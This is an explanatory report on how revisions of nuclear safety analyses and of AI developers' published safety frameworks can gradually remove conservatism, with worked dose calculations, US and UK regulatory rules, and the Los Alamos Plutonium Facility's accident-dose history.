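# Loss of conservatism in revised safety analyses and AI safety frameworks

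## What conservatism in a safety analysis is, and what counts as losing it

Anyone who runs a nuclear plant, a chemical works or another hazardous facility has to argue in advance that an accident there would not do unacceptable harm. Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a safety case, and it has to show that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody knows exactly how an accident would go, so the people who write safety cases usually assume something worse than they expect. This practice is called conservatism. Safety cases last for decades and their owners revise them many times, and each revision can make the assumptions a little less pessimistic. Engineers often have good grounds for this, but the worry is that revisions can also remove conservatism without good grounds, in steps too small for anyone to object to. The same worry applies to AI safety frameworks,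 documents with a related purpose that AI developers have published since 2023 and also revise.

### Safety cases and the accidents they cover

A British nuclear site licence requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case. The national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence in its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), and expects the operator to own it and keep it current. The operator must update it in response to modifications, incidents, test results, new research, ageing equipment and changes in the neighbourhood, and must also review it fully at regular intervals. The US Department of Energy's form of safety case for its nuclear facilities is the documented safety analysis, which sets out a facility's hazards, its possible accidents and the controls it needs.

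No operator can analyse every conceivable accident in equal depth, so there has to be a cut-off. The design basis is the set of accidents and conditions that the operator must show the facility can withstand. Under ONR's draft an operator may leave out faults in the facility that it expects less than about once in 100,000 years. For the rest, the dose that a person outside the fence may receive depends on how likely the fault is: 1 millisievert (mSv) if it could happen more than once in 1,000 years, 10 mSv down to once in 10,000 years, and 100 mSv down to once in 100,000. ONR regards anything above these levels as an unacceptable risk. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. Natural sources give most people two or three a year, and 10 mSv make one rem, the older unit still common in the United States.)

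### One accident, calculated twice

In a hypothetical case, a fire starts in a room where an operator stores radioactive powder. The operator expects such a fire about once in 50,000 years, so the dose limit at the fence is 100 mSv. An analyst multiplies four numbers to find the dose.

| Factor | Best estimate | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| Powder in the room | 500 g | 1,000 g |
| Fraction that the fire makes airborne | 0.001 | 0.002 |
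| Fraction of the airborne powder that escapes the building | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dose at the fence per gram that escapes | 40 mSv | 80 mSv |
| **Dose at the fence** | **2 mSv** | **80 mSv** |

The cautious column is based on a room as full as the operating rules allow, the worst result from laboratory fires, filters in poor condition, and a still night when smoke drifts to the fence barely diluted. Each of these is believable, and together they give a figure forty times the best estimate.

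The neighbours are protected by both the conservatism, which is the factor of forty, and the margin, which is the difference between the calculated value and the limit, here 20 mSv. (Engineers also use "margin" for the difference between the limit and actual failure, here between 100 mSv and a dose that would make somebody ill.) A manager who reads only the summary of the safety case sees the 20 mSv but not the factor of forty. That factor is in the inputs, and a later analyst may not recognise it as conservatism.

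*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide British nuclear operators wrote for their own analysts through the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, gives an example of a conservative result: a worker's dose that the analyst puts at 60 mSv when the best estimate is 15 mSv. Analysts choose the worse value either because they are uncertain or because it saves them work, as when they treat every sealed radioactive source in a collection as if it were the strongest. Removing caution that was there only to save work doesn't reduce anyone's protection. But analysts do not always record their reason, or even that they made a cautious choice, so someone revising the case twenty years later may be unable to tell which cautious choices cover a real uncertainty.

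### Four changes with the same result

If the operator of the powder store wanted a figure further below the 100 mSv limit than 80 mSv, any of these would provide it.

| Change | Dose | Limit | The danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant improvement: the operator halves the powder it allows in the room | 40 mSv | 100 mSv | Falls |
| Better data: new fire tests show that at most 0.001 of the powder becomes airborne | 40 mSv | 100 mSv | Unchanged, but better known |
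| Less cautious assumption: the analyst replaces the still night with typical weather | 40 mSv | 100 mSv | Unchanged |
| Relaxed limit: the regulator moves the limit to 200 mSv | 80 mSv | 200 mSv | Unchanged |

In every row, the dose falls from 80 to 40 per cent of the limit, but only the smaller stock of powder makes the neighbours safer. The fire tests give the operator a sound reason to lower the estimate. The switch from a still night to typical weather isn't based on new evidence, and it means the operator no longer prepares for still nights, which will sometimes occur. The higher limit doesn't change the calculated dose, but it increases the harm the regulator will tolerate.

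Real revisions are seldom this clear-cut, and it is especially easy to confuse better data with a less cautious assumption. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste. Their average activity is 0.3 gigabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), nine in ten fall below 2.0, and the highest so far reached 29. An analyst who switches from assuming the highest value to assuming the 90th percentile cuts the calculated dose by a factor of more than fourteen without taking any new measurements. The forum recognises this problem. With waste like this, assuming a value below the maximum might give a worker dose of 19 millisieverts (mSv), just under the 20 mSv at which design basis analysis becomes necessary, while assuming the maximum would give 160 mSv. The forum suggests treating the most active 1 per cent as a separate case.

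A plant improvement can also fail to justify the reduction in risk claimed for it. The same guide describes a safety case author who learned that a facility had had two fires within ten years, argued that the operator had since taken steps to prevent a recurrence, and then assumed one fire in 10,000 years. That is about 2,000 times lower than the rate on the facility's own record. The steps may have been good, but there were other possible causes of fire that had not yet led to one.

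### Why less caution can be right

Giving up a cautious assumption can be justified, because cautious inputs multiply. If three inputs are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the result is a thousand times worse, and the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum observes that analysts often fail to notice this. One British licensee routinely calculated both a "worst case" and a "best estimate" for doses from inhaled or swallowed material, and found a factor of around 200 between them. The best estimate itself turned out to contain so many cautious assumptions that the reviewers thought it conservative enough to use. The forum's approach is to use a high value (roughly the 95th percentile) for two of the inputs and averages for the rest.

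Exaggerated dose estimates can cause harm because operators act on them. They send maintenance workers to inspect equipment more often than the hazard warrants, which exposes the workers to radiation unnecessarily. They put off dismantling an old facility because the safety case makes the job too complicated, which leaves the hazard in place. At one plant, the operator installed an interlock to keep a door shut whenever radiation behind it was high. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door opened because the fuel was far too weakly radioactive to trip the interlock. In another case, excess caution created a new way to have an accident. Designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, sized for the hottest liquid they could imagine. The liquid got too cold, so operators took two coils out of service. Nobody noticed until a later safety review that an idle coil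 could leak, fill with radioactive liquid and carry it outside the shielding when somebody reopened it.

These examples come from operators, who pay for safety equipment and so have a reason to want less conservatism. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's defence sites but runs no plant, also accepted the principle, and its acceptance counts for more. It wrote to the Secretary of Energy that "unrealistic conservatism can undermine the process" of developing and implementing safety controls, and that it had encouraged the department to reduce it. According to the Board, an analyst may legitimately account for the physical limits of the equipment as it stands (a vessel cannot spill more than it holds) and may decline to assume two conditions at once when one rules out the other. Both reductions rest on facts about the plant.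 But the Board wrote mainly to complain about analyses that were not cautious enough, and it suspected that the wish to save money by eliminating conservatism was part of the cause.

In Britain, recent pressure for less caution has come from the government. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) attributed "overly conservative outcomes" to local decisions about risk and criticized the layers of caution in waste management. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on the review's interim findings, suggested that operators may add caution to get a safety case approved at the first attempt, especially if they have little incentive to control costs. If that is right, many safety cases start out with unnecessary pessimism, and a later reduction in conservatism is not by itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

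When a calculated dose is just above a threshold, say between 20 and 40 mSv, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum advises analysts to look intensively for excessive conservatism to remove, provided that enough remains to cover the uncertainty. When the dose is 19 mSv and the calculation is demonstrably cautious, it advises them to use that figure. Each piece of advice is sensible, but together they lead analysts to search harder for errors when the dose is too high. Analysts will therefore find an overlooked pessimism in a result of 25 mSv but may well miss an overlooked optimism in a result of 19 mSv. The forum does tell analysts to check their work for errors in both directions. Unless they do, calculated doses will tend to drift downwards over many revisions, even if every correction is sound.

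### Telling a justified reduction from erosion

Unjustified erosion is a reduction in conservatism that no new evidence, physical improvement or stated and defensible reason supports. Four questions help to identify it:

1. Did whoever made the change disclose it?
2. Did they give a reason?
3. Does the evidence support the reason?
4. Did anyone consider the total effect of this change and the earlier ones?

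A change can fail one question and pass the rest. If the operator of the powder store adopts the new fire-test result without saying so, it has a disclosure problem, but its lower dose is sound. If it openly says it will assume typical weather because the old assumption was expensive, it has disclosed the change and given a reason, but expense has no bearing on how far smoke travels. The author in the example of the two fires gave a relevant reason without enough evidence to support it.

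The question about total effect reveals a problem that the others miss. Suppose inspectors find 30 per cent more powder in the room than the analysis allowed for, and the operator correctly answers that the weather assumption is pessimistic by a factor of two, which more than covers the increase. A year later the filters prove 30 per cent leakier than the analyst supposed, and then a new study raises the dose per gram by 30 per cent. The operator gives the same answer both times, but the three changes together raise the dose by a factor of 2.2, which is more than the weather assumption can cover. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes this pattern, in which people quote one conservatism in reply to a series of surprises until they have "used up" all of it. ONR touches on this in its draft when it suggests considering the combined effect of multiple conservatisms, and again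 when it asks periodic reviews to evaluate whether adequate safety margins remain.

The same questions apply to a relaxed limit. In July 2026, ONR proposed raising several of the levels below which its inspectors should stop asking for improvements. For a design basis accident, the level would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv for people off site and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv for people on site. These levels guide the regulator's attention and are not legal dose limits, but under the draft an inspector would not treat a fault as significant if its dose fell below them. ONR (2026) disclosed the change by printing the new values beside those from the 2014 edition, but it did not compare them with earlier editions. It justified the new levels for routine yearly doses by citing the radiation regulations and, for people off site, how accurately such small doses can be measured. For the accident levels, it gave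 only the general reasons that the new values reflect modern standards and that risks below them are too low to deserve a regulator's time. ONR plans to publish the final text by the end of 2026.

### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or take other action. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with a basic scientific education significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer then runs evaluations, which test whether a model is near a threshold. If it is, the framework requires safeguards, chiefly security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and measures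 to stop users from exploiting the dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in March 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting deployment, and seven stated conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for their own revision.

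A plant's safety analysis is mostly a calculation about a physical thing, whereas an AI safety framework is mostly a set of promises. Part of the framework's conservatism lies in when a promise is triggered, which depends on how far below real danger the developer sets the threshold and how hard its testers try to bring out everything the model can do (seven of the twelve policies expressed an intention to try this). The rest lies in how strongly the promise binds the developer. In passages that METR quoted, Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model at its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI's draft listed benchmarks that "could be used" to measure dangerous capability. Meta's wording commits it to far more than xAI's does, although neither passage contains a quantity.

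The four changes to the powder store all have counterparts here. A developer can build better safeguards, or learn from better tests that a model is less capable than it feared. It can also start treating borderline results as below the threshold, or raise the threshold. Unlike in the powder calculation, it can also keep the threshold and weaken its commitment about what happens when a model reaches it, from "will pause" to "will consider pausing". METR describes these policies as voluntary, so the company that argues a model is safe also sets the limit.

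METR also noted that there is no agreed way to decide what level of risk is acceptable. AI safety frameworks have no dose to subtract from a limit, and so no numerical margin to track. To tell whether a framework has become less cautious, a reader has to compare the wording of its versions for material changes, meaning those that alter what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses or what follows. If the developer's own account of the new version does not identify a material change, that change is a silent revision and fails the question about disclosure, whatever its merits. The total effect of revisions matters as much for promises as for doses, so a reader has to compare the current version with the first one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

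## Calculations of how small changes use up a margin

The combined effect of small revisions is easiest to study in nuclear safety, where much of it can be calculated by multiplication. An analyst can take several changes that would each pass review and calculate their combined effect. This shows whether the usual methods and rules would allow a plant to lose its conservatism this way, and in how many steps. Establishing whether any real plant did so requires that plant's records.

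### The release formula and four defensible halvings

The calculation for the hypothetical powder store, which multiplied four numbers, was a shortened version of one that analysts use across the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. In full, the amount of radioactive material that an accident puts into the outside air, in particles small enough to breathe in, is

release = MAR × DR × ARF × RF × LPF

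- MAR, the material at risk, is the amount that the accident could reach.
- DR, the damage ratio, is the fraction of it that the accident actually affects.
- ARF, the airborne release fraction, is the fraction of the affected material that becomes suspended in air.
- RF, the respirable fraction, is the fraction of the airborne material that is fine enough to reach the lungs.
- LPF, the leak path factor, is the fraction that gets out of the building.

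To convert the release into a dose, the analyst multiplies it by three more factors: a dispersion factor (how concentrated the material is in the air at the fence, for a given rate of release), a person's breathing rate, and the dose per gram inhaled. The powder store example combined these three into one figure, 80 mSv per gram that escapes.

Suppose that the operator of the store now reviews its cautious analysis and halves four of the five release factors.

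| Factor | Before | After | The analyst's ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | 1,000 g | 1,000 g | No change |
| DR | 1 | 0.5 | Half the powder turns out to be in steel cans that survive fire tests |
| ARF | 0.002 | 0.001 | The worst laboratory result came from a hotter fire than this room is likely to have |
| RF | 1 | 0.5 | Measurements show that half the powder is too coarse to breathe in |
| LPF | 0.5 | 0.25 | Staff test the filters every year, so they are probably in fair condition |
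| **Release** | **1 g** | **0.0625 g** | |
| **Dose at the fence** | **80 mSv** | **5 mSv** | |

The calculated dose falls sixteenfold, although the powder in the store hasn't changed. A reviewer could reasonably accept each of the four revisions. Two of them, for the cans and the coarse particles, use facts about the store that the first analyst didn't have, and these also lower the best estimate, from 2 mSv to 0.5 mSv. For the airborne fraction and the filters, the analyst has replaced a pessimistic value with a more likely one. As a result, the conservatism has shrunk from a factor of forty to a factor of ten, while the margin below the 100 mSv limit has grown from 20 mSv to 95 mSv.

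A factor of ten may well be enough, but the factors are not independent. A fire hot enough to burst the cans would also lift more powder into the air and damage the filters. In that fire, three of the four factors return to their old values and the dose is 40 mSv, eight times the revised figure. Someone who reviews the changes one at a time, perhaps years apart, is not prompted to ask whether a single fire could invalidate three of them.

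The operator can also use the new margin to store more powder. With sixteen times as much, the calculated dose returns to 80 mSv, which is still acceptable. A manager comparing the two summaries would see no difference, but the best estimate of the dose from a fire would have risen from 0.5 mSv to 8 mSv.

### Changes that US reactor operators may make without asking

In the United States, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) sets out which changes a power reactor's operator may make on its own authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the rule. The plant's final safety analysis report serves as its safety case, and the operator updates it as the plant changes.

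The current text, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lists eight effects that require an operator to get a licence amendment before making a change. Four are "more than minimal" increases in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, and the consequences of either. The other four are the possibility of a new type of accident, the possibility of a malfunction with a new result, exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, and departing from the safety report's method of calculation. For any other change, unless it affects the technical specifications in the licence, the operator writes an evaluation, keeps it on file, and sends the NRC a brief description of the change and a summary of the evaluation at least every 24 months.

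The 1999 revision introduced the word "minimal". *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, reports that the commissioners had asked for a rule allowing minimal increases, "where minimal is greater than negligible". The staff looked for a number to define a minimal increase in probability but could not find one that suited all accidents. They also conceded that an engineer judging probabilities without numbers can't tell a minimal increase from a negligible one.

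An increase in a calculated dose counts as minimal if it is no more than 10 per cent of the difference between the previous calculated value and the regulatory limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, gives an example in a draft appendix (NEI, 2011) to NEI 96-07, the NRC-endorsed guidance that most operators follow. The calculated dose is 4 rem and the limit is 25 rem, so the operator may add up to 2.1 rem, and a change that adds 1.4 rem is minimal.

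Each change resets the allowance, because the allowance depends on the previous value. An operator that uses all of it at every step keeps nine tenths of the remaining margin, so after *n* steps it has 0.9 to the power *n* of the original margin left.

| Changes made | Calculated dose | Share of original margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 rem | 100% |
| 1 | 6.1 rem | 90% |
| 5 | 12.6 rem | 59% |
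| 10 | 17.7 rem | 35% |
| 20 | 22.4 rem | 12% |

Ten changes raise the dose more than fourfold, from 4 to 17.7 rem, and none of them requires the operator to get permission on account of the dose. The same increase made as a single change would have needed a licence amendment. The dose never reaches 25 rem, however many changes the operator makes. The calculation is a worst case because it assumes that every change uses its full allowance and that none lowers the dose. For some kinds of accident, the NRC's reviewers also use guideline doses well below 25 rem, and the sequence stops sooner where an operator has to respect one of those.

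The NRC (1999) anticipated some of these problems when it issued the revised rule. One was the manoeuvre with the powder store, in which an operator revises its analysis, updates its safety report, and later finds that a change to the plant needs no approval because the revised analysis still gives an acceptable result. The rule therefore treats a new method of calculation as a change in itself. An operator may alter part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. The commissioners were also wary of operators bundling several changes into one evaluation so that a helpful change would offset a harmful one.

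Neither safeguard covers the sum of separate changes. Two commenters on the draft feared that operators would have to search all their past evaluations for the most conservative result and measure new changes from there. The NRC replied that the rule did not require this. An operator therefore measures each change against the plant as it stands after the last one. On the four questions about erosion, a change under 10 CFR 50.59 does well on disclosure and reasons, because the operator must write down its grounds and report them. An inspector could add up the doses from successive reports, but the rule does not require anyone to do so.

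The rule treats barriers differently from doses. Until 1999 an operator needed approval for a change that reduced the "margin of safety" in the basis for the plant's technical specifications. NEI proposed replacing that test with one that a change fails only if it causes a design limit to be exceeded or altered, and the text now in force is close to its proposal. A single change that raises the calculated pressure in a reactor's containment building from 75 to 99 per cent of the design limit passes this test. Travers reports NEI's argument that engineers built conservative margins into the limits when they set them and that plants routinely run close to those limits. On this view the space below the limit is spare, because the protection lies above it. That is right if the calculation is as pessimistic as the analysts believe, but if it contains an unnoticed error, the space below the limit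 was also covering that error.

The rule may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor regulations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the rewrite includes measures to update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis.

### Trying again after a bad result

An operator can raise its chance of passing by rechecking only the results that are too high, even if every analyst is unbiased. Suppose that the true dose from an accident is exactly at the limit, and that each analysis is as likely to come out too high as too low. A single analysis then passes half the time. If the operator orders a new, independent analysis after each failure, up to three in all, and files the first pass, it ends up without a pass only if all three fail. Its chance of passing is therefore 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 per cent.

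The dose used in the safety case is also too low on average. If the true dose is at the limit and the analyses scatter around it with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the limit, those that pass average 84 per cent of the limit, and the operator records a margin of 16 per cent where none exists. Repeating the analysis also helps unsafe plants pass. If the true dose is far enough above the limit that a single analysis passes 20 per cent of the time, three attempts produce at least one pass 49 per cent of the time.

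In practice, a second analysis is not independent of the first, because the analyst usually reuses most of the earlier data and the same computer model. An error in the first analysis therefore tends to survive into the second, so repetition raises the chance of a pass by less than in the example. But the second analyst may well be looking for pessimism to remove, which makes a pass more likely. The size of the bias at a real plant is therefore hard to guess. It is simple to remove in principle. If the operator commissions three analyses regardless of the first result and averages them, an accident with a true dose at the limit passes half the time, as it should.

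### Cautious methods and realistic ones

Reactor analysts allow for what they don't know in two broad ways. One is conservative calculation, as in the cautious version of the powder store's dose. The *SMAP Technical Note* (2006), a working paper from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, through which industrial countries cooperate on nuclear power, describes the American approach. The operator has to show that the plant can cope with an accident even if the outside electricity supply and the most important single piece of equipment both fail at the same moment as the accident. The calculation also uses pessimistic values for such things as decay heat, the heat that fuel goes on producing after the reactor shuts down.

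The alternative is a best-estimate calculation plus uncertainty. The analyst uses the most realistic model available, assigns each uncertain input a range of values, and runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges. The result is a spread of outcomes, and the analyst compares a high point of the spread with the limit. A common choice is the 95th percentile, which fewer runs can bound than one might expect. The chance that any one run falls below the true 95th percentile is 0.95, so the chance that 59 runs all do is 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5 per cent. An analyst who takes the highest of 59 runs can be 95 per cent confident that it lies above the 95th percentile. (The guarantee is for one set of runs. If the analyst throws away a set that fails and draws another, the chance of wrongly passing a plant whose 95th percentile is at the limit goes from about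 5 per cent to nearly 14 after three sets.)

Some analyses are hybrids, such as those that use a realistic model with pessimistic starting conditions. US operators may choose between a realistic analysis of a loss-of-coolant accident and one that follows Appendix K, a set of assumptions that the regulations prescribe. According to the NRC, most of their analyses in 2000 used Appendix K.

Switching from a conservative calculation to a realistic one can produce a large margin at once. In an invented example, the metal cladding around a reactor's fuel must stay below 1,100 °C in an accident. The conservative calculation gives 1,080 °C. The realistic one gives 900 °C as the most likely value and about 1,000 °C as the 95th percentile. The margin grows from 20 degrees to about 100 without any change to the reactor.

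The revised analysis is better in one respect, because the caution that the first analyst scattered through the inputs is now in a stated range that others can check. But the range covers only the uncertainties that the revising analyst thought of. Replacing a pessimistic assumption about decay heat with a realistic one also removes some protection against unrelated mistakes elsewhere in the model.

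### Power uprates

Operators often use a newly found margin to run the reactor at higher power. A power uprate is permission to exceed the power that the regulator originally licensed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implications of power uprates on safety margins of nuclear power plants* (2004), the record of an agency meeting in Vienna, observes that electricity companies generally tend to take advantage of unnecessarily large conservatisms to uprate power, extend plant life and use fuel more economically. The participants called the first step, obtaining margin through less conservative calculations, "margin generation". They noted that margin is most profitable when an operator can gain it without altering any equipment.

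Power uprates of up to about 2 per cent come mainly from better measurement and calculation. Those of up to about 7 per cent involve changes to instrument settings and sometimes significant work on equipment, and the largest, up to 20 per cent, can require major modifications. The smallest are the easiest to defend. Until June 2000, the NRC required analysts who followed Appendix K to assume that the reactor was at 102 per cent of its licensed power when the accident began, to allow for error in measuring the power. An operator that installs a meter accurate to half a per cent can raise the power by 1.5 per cent and stay within the 102 per cent already analysed. The new meter removes most of the error that the allowance was meant to cover, but the reactor produces slightly more heat than before, so an accident would start from a slightly worse position.

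The IAEA meeting did not settle how much margin an operator must keep. Some regulators let the distance between the calculated value and the limit shrink so long as the plant meets the limit. The report states that this distance can be zero without reducing safety, provided the calculation is accurate and the margin between the limit and actual failure remains. Several countries proposed another approach, which would allow a limited short-term increase in risk while risk falls over the long term.

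Changes made for economic reasons can also increase a margin. Between 1995 and 2000, the Atucha I reactor in Argentina switched from natural to slightly enriched uranium to cut fuel costs. The change also evened out the power along the length of the core, which brought the highest local power further below its limit. Engineers worried that the new fuel might let the power swing from one end of the core to the other, but when they simulated such swings, the local power stayed below the limit throughout. The IAEA report adds that a large uprate makes the operator, the manufacturer and the regulator restudy the plant's design, which it says has restored knowledge they had lost.

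The participants were less comfortable with the accumulation of small changes. They warned that changes that do not individually warrant a thorough review may add up over the years until the plant's condition lies outside anything its safety report covers. They recommended that operators assess all changes together. Their judgement deserves weight because they were experienced and came from many countries, but they did not report how many plants this had happened at.

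### Comparing load with capacity

In 1998, a committee of regulators at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency named the possible erosion of safety margins as a subject for research, and in December 2003 the agency set up an international group to work on it. The group's final report, *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), starts from the concern that uprates, longer plant lives and heavier use of fuel could reduce the original margins even while the plant meets every regulatory requirement. It adds that the joint effect of several changes can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, an uprate leaves operators less time to start emergency cooling, which makes a slower pump matter more.

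Neither standard kind of analysis was good at detecting this. Conservative analysis gives a margin for each accident on a short list, but it is difficult to judge the safety of the whole plant from these margins. Probabilistic analysis covers far more sequences of events but usually records only whether each ends in success or failure. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency working paper gives the example of a backup water system with three pumping trains, any one of which is enough to prevent core damage. A standard probabilistic analysis records a success whether one train works or all three do, so it can miss a change that makes the spare trains more important.

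The group combined the two. For every sequence of events that is not negligibly rare, the analyst estimates the load on a barrier (the cladding temperature, say) and the barrier's capacity to withstand it, both as ranges. The margin is then expressed as the probability that the load exceeds the capacity. The analyst multiplies this probability by the frequency of the sequence and adds up the results for all the sequences to get a figure for the whole plant, both with and without the proposed changes.

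The invented reactor shows that the probability of failure can rise much faster than the margin shrinks. Suppose its cladding temperature in the accident is 900 °C, with a standard deviation of 60 °C, and the cladding actually fails at 1,200 °C, with a standard deviation of 80 °C. The gap is 300 °C and the combined standard deviation is 100 °C. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the cladding temperature exceeds the failure temperature in about 0.13 per cent of such accidents. The operator then uses the 100 °C it gained by changing its method to raise the power until the most likely temperature is 1,000 °C. The 95th percentile is just under 1,100 °C, so the reactor still meets its limit. The gap has shrunk by a third, but the probability of failure has risen about seventeenfold, to 2.3 per cent.

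The same arithmetic can also justify a smaller gap when uncertainty falls. If new experiments cut the combined standard deviation from 100 degrees to 67, a gap of 200 degrees gives the same 0.13 per cent as before.

*A Perspective on the Use of Risk Informed Safety Margin Characterization* (Hess, 2014) reported trials of this approach by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body of the electricity industry. One trial simulated an accident in which a common American design of reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators. The operators then have to cool the core by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. The researchers ran the simulation at the licensed power and at four hypothetical uprates, in steps of 5 per cent up to 120 per cent of the licensed power.

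In most cases each step used up only a little margin, but in a few there was what Hess calls a "cliff edge". With one charging pump working, no safety injection pumps, no relief valves open and the main coolant pumps still running, the chance of core damage was negligible at 110 per cent power but not at 115. An operator that had taken two steps of 5 per cent without any visible effect would have had no warning about the third. Rules that allow changes because each is small depend on small changes having small effects, which is not the case at a cliff edge.

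The researchers also looked at ways to restore the lost margin for a plant at 120 per cent power. Having the operators start emergency cooling earlier was cheap and lowered the probability of core damage, but the probability remained significant. Fitting either stronger injection pumps or larger relief valves restored the margin to its level before the uprate, and fitting both raised it above that level.

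## One plutonium plant's accident dose across its revisions

Letters and staff reports from the US government trace one plant's calculated accident dose from 2008 to 2024. The plant is the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It was built in the 1970s and stands about a kilometre from the site boundary. Its staff make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and power sources that run on the heat of plutonium-238, which has a much shorter half-life than weapons plutonium. The most serious accident in its safety analysis is an earthquake followed by a fire. In this scenario, gloveboxes (the cabinets in which staff handle plutonium) fall over and spill their contents, the fire lifts some of the spilled powder into the air, and smoke carries it out of the building.

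A contractor runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The contractor writes the plant's documented safety analysis, and NNSA's local office approves it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board) reviews the analysis and makes recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy can reject.

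The analysts compare the dose at the site boundary with the evaluation guideline of 25 rem (250 mSv). If the dose without any safety controls approaches 25 rem, the plant must have safety-class controls, the department's highest grade. They then calculate a second dose that takes those controls into account. The doses below are these second doses unless noted otherwise. According to DNFSB's *Recommendation 2010-1, Safety Analysis Requirements for Defining Adequate Protection for the Public* (2010), the department's standard treats 25 rem as a dose that has no significant effect on health, not as an acceptable exposure for the public.

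### From 2,000 rem to 23

In December 2008, NNSA approved the plant's first major new safety analysis since 1996. The analysts assumed that a fire would engulf the whole laboratory floor and that 40 per cent of the airborne plutonium would escape the building. They calculated a dose of more than 2,000 rem, roughly a hundred times the guideline. In October 2009, the Board responded with Recommendation 2009-2, which urged the department to reduce the danger from earthquakes immediately and in the long term.

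The department accepted it. The Department of Energy's *Letter From Secretary of Energy Accepting Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2010) says the laboratory had already removed nearly 11 tons of combustible material, fitted 195 heat-resistant filters and repackaged 60 containers of plutonium-238. The laboratory also planned a switch to cut off electricity automatically in an earthquake, and active confinement, in which fans keep drawing the building's air through filters during an accident. Meanwhile, the contractor had submitted a revised analysis with a dose about 15 times lower, achieved by setting stricter limits on how much plutonium the plant could hold, both in total and in each form, such as metal, liquid or powder.

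A new study of local earthquakes then predicted stronger shaking, which made a collapse of the building more credible. The Department of Energy's *Public Health Risk Posed by the Plutonium Facility*, a paper from January 2012, reports a calculated dose of 2,100 rem for an earthquake, fire and partial collapse expected once in 5,000 years. By October 2011 the laboratory had strengthened the structure, and the paper gives 143 rem for an accident expected once in 2,000 years. With mid-range assumptions in place of the cautious ones, these two doses fell to 17 rem and 2 rem, though the paper warns that a real accident would exceed those lower figures half the time. By the department's own reckoning, then, the original calculations were very conservative.

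Also in October 2011, NNSA approved a new documented safety analysis that put the dose at 23 rem, just under the guideline. In a letter dated 18 June 2012, DNFSB (2012) acknowledged the physical upgrades but rejected the 23 rem figure. Its staff attributed the roughly hundredfold drop in the dose estimate since 2008 to changes in four of the factors in the release formula, and estimated that the dose should still exceed 100 rem.

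| Factor | 2008 analysis | 2011 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | Higher limit | Nearly 50 per cent lower, with separate limits for each form |
| Leak path factor | 40 per cent for the fire, 5 per cent for the spill | 18 per cent for the fire, 5 per cent for the spill |
| Respirable fraction of fine plutonium-238 powder | 1.0 in a fire | 0.1 in a fire, 0.3 in a spill |
| Airborne release fraction | No value in the Board's letter | No value in the Board's letter |

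Three changes could roughly account for the fall in the estimated dose. The stricter material limits reduced it by a factor of 15 in the contractor's 2010 draft. The leak path factor for the fire fell by a factor of 2.2, and the Board's staff estimated that the lower respirable fraction reduced the dose by a factor of 3.3. The product of these factors is 109, close to the total reduction. The match may be partly luck, because the figures come from different drafts and the factors interact. The contractor also changed its assumptions about weather, breathing rate and how fast the body absorbs plutonium.

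The material limits were the largest cause and the easiest to justify. Halving the total quantity accounts for only a factor of two, so most of the factor of 15 must have come from the separate limits on each form, which prohibit the laboratory from filling the building with the most dangerous kind of powder. These restrictions are real, but they make the neighbours safer only to the extent that the plant would otherwise have held more of that powder.

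### The factors in dispute

The respirable fraction mattered because the plutonium-238 powder was one of the largest contributors to the dose. Its particles behave in air like droplets about 3.5 microns across, and anything up to 10 microns counts as respirable, so practically all of the powder is already respirable. The department's handbook gives 0.01 as the highest respirable fraction measured for powder in a fire, but those experiments used much coarser powder, of 15 to 150 microns. The contractor's analysts multiplied the value by ten to allow for this. They didn't use 1.0 because, they argued, fine particles clump together.

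The Board's staff called the factor of ten arbitrary. The evidence for clumping came from uranium oxide, but plutonium-238 generates its own heat and so tends to stay dry, which should make it clump less. The staff acknowledged that few tests had used the right material and that the literature was contradictory. They estimated that the dose would be 3.3 times higher with a value of 1.0 for both the fire and the spill.

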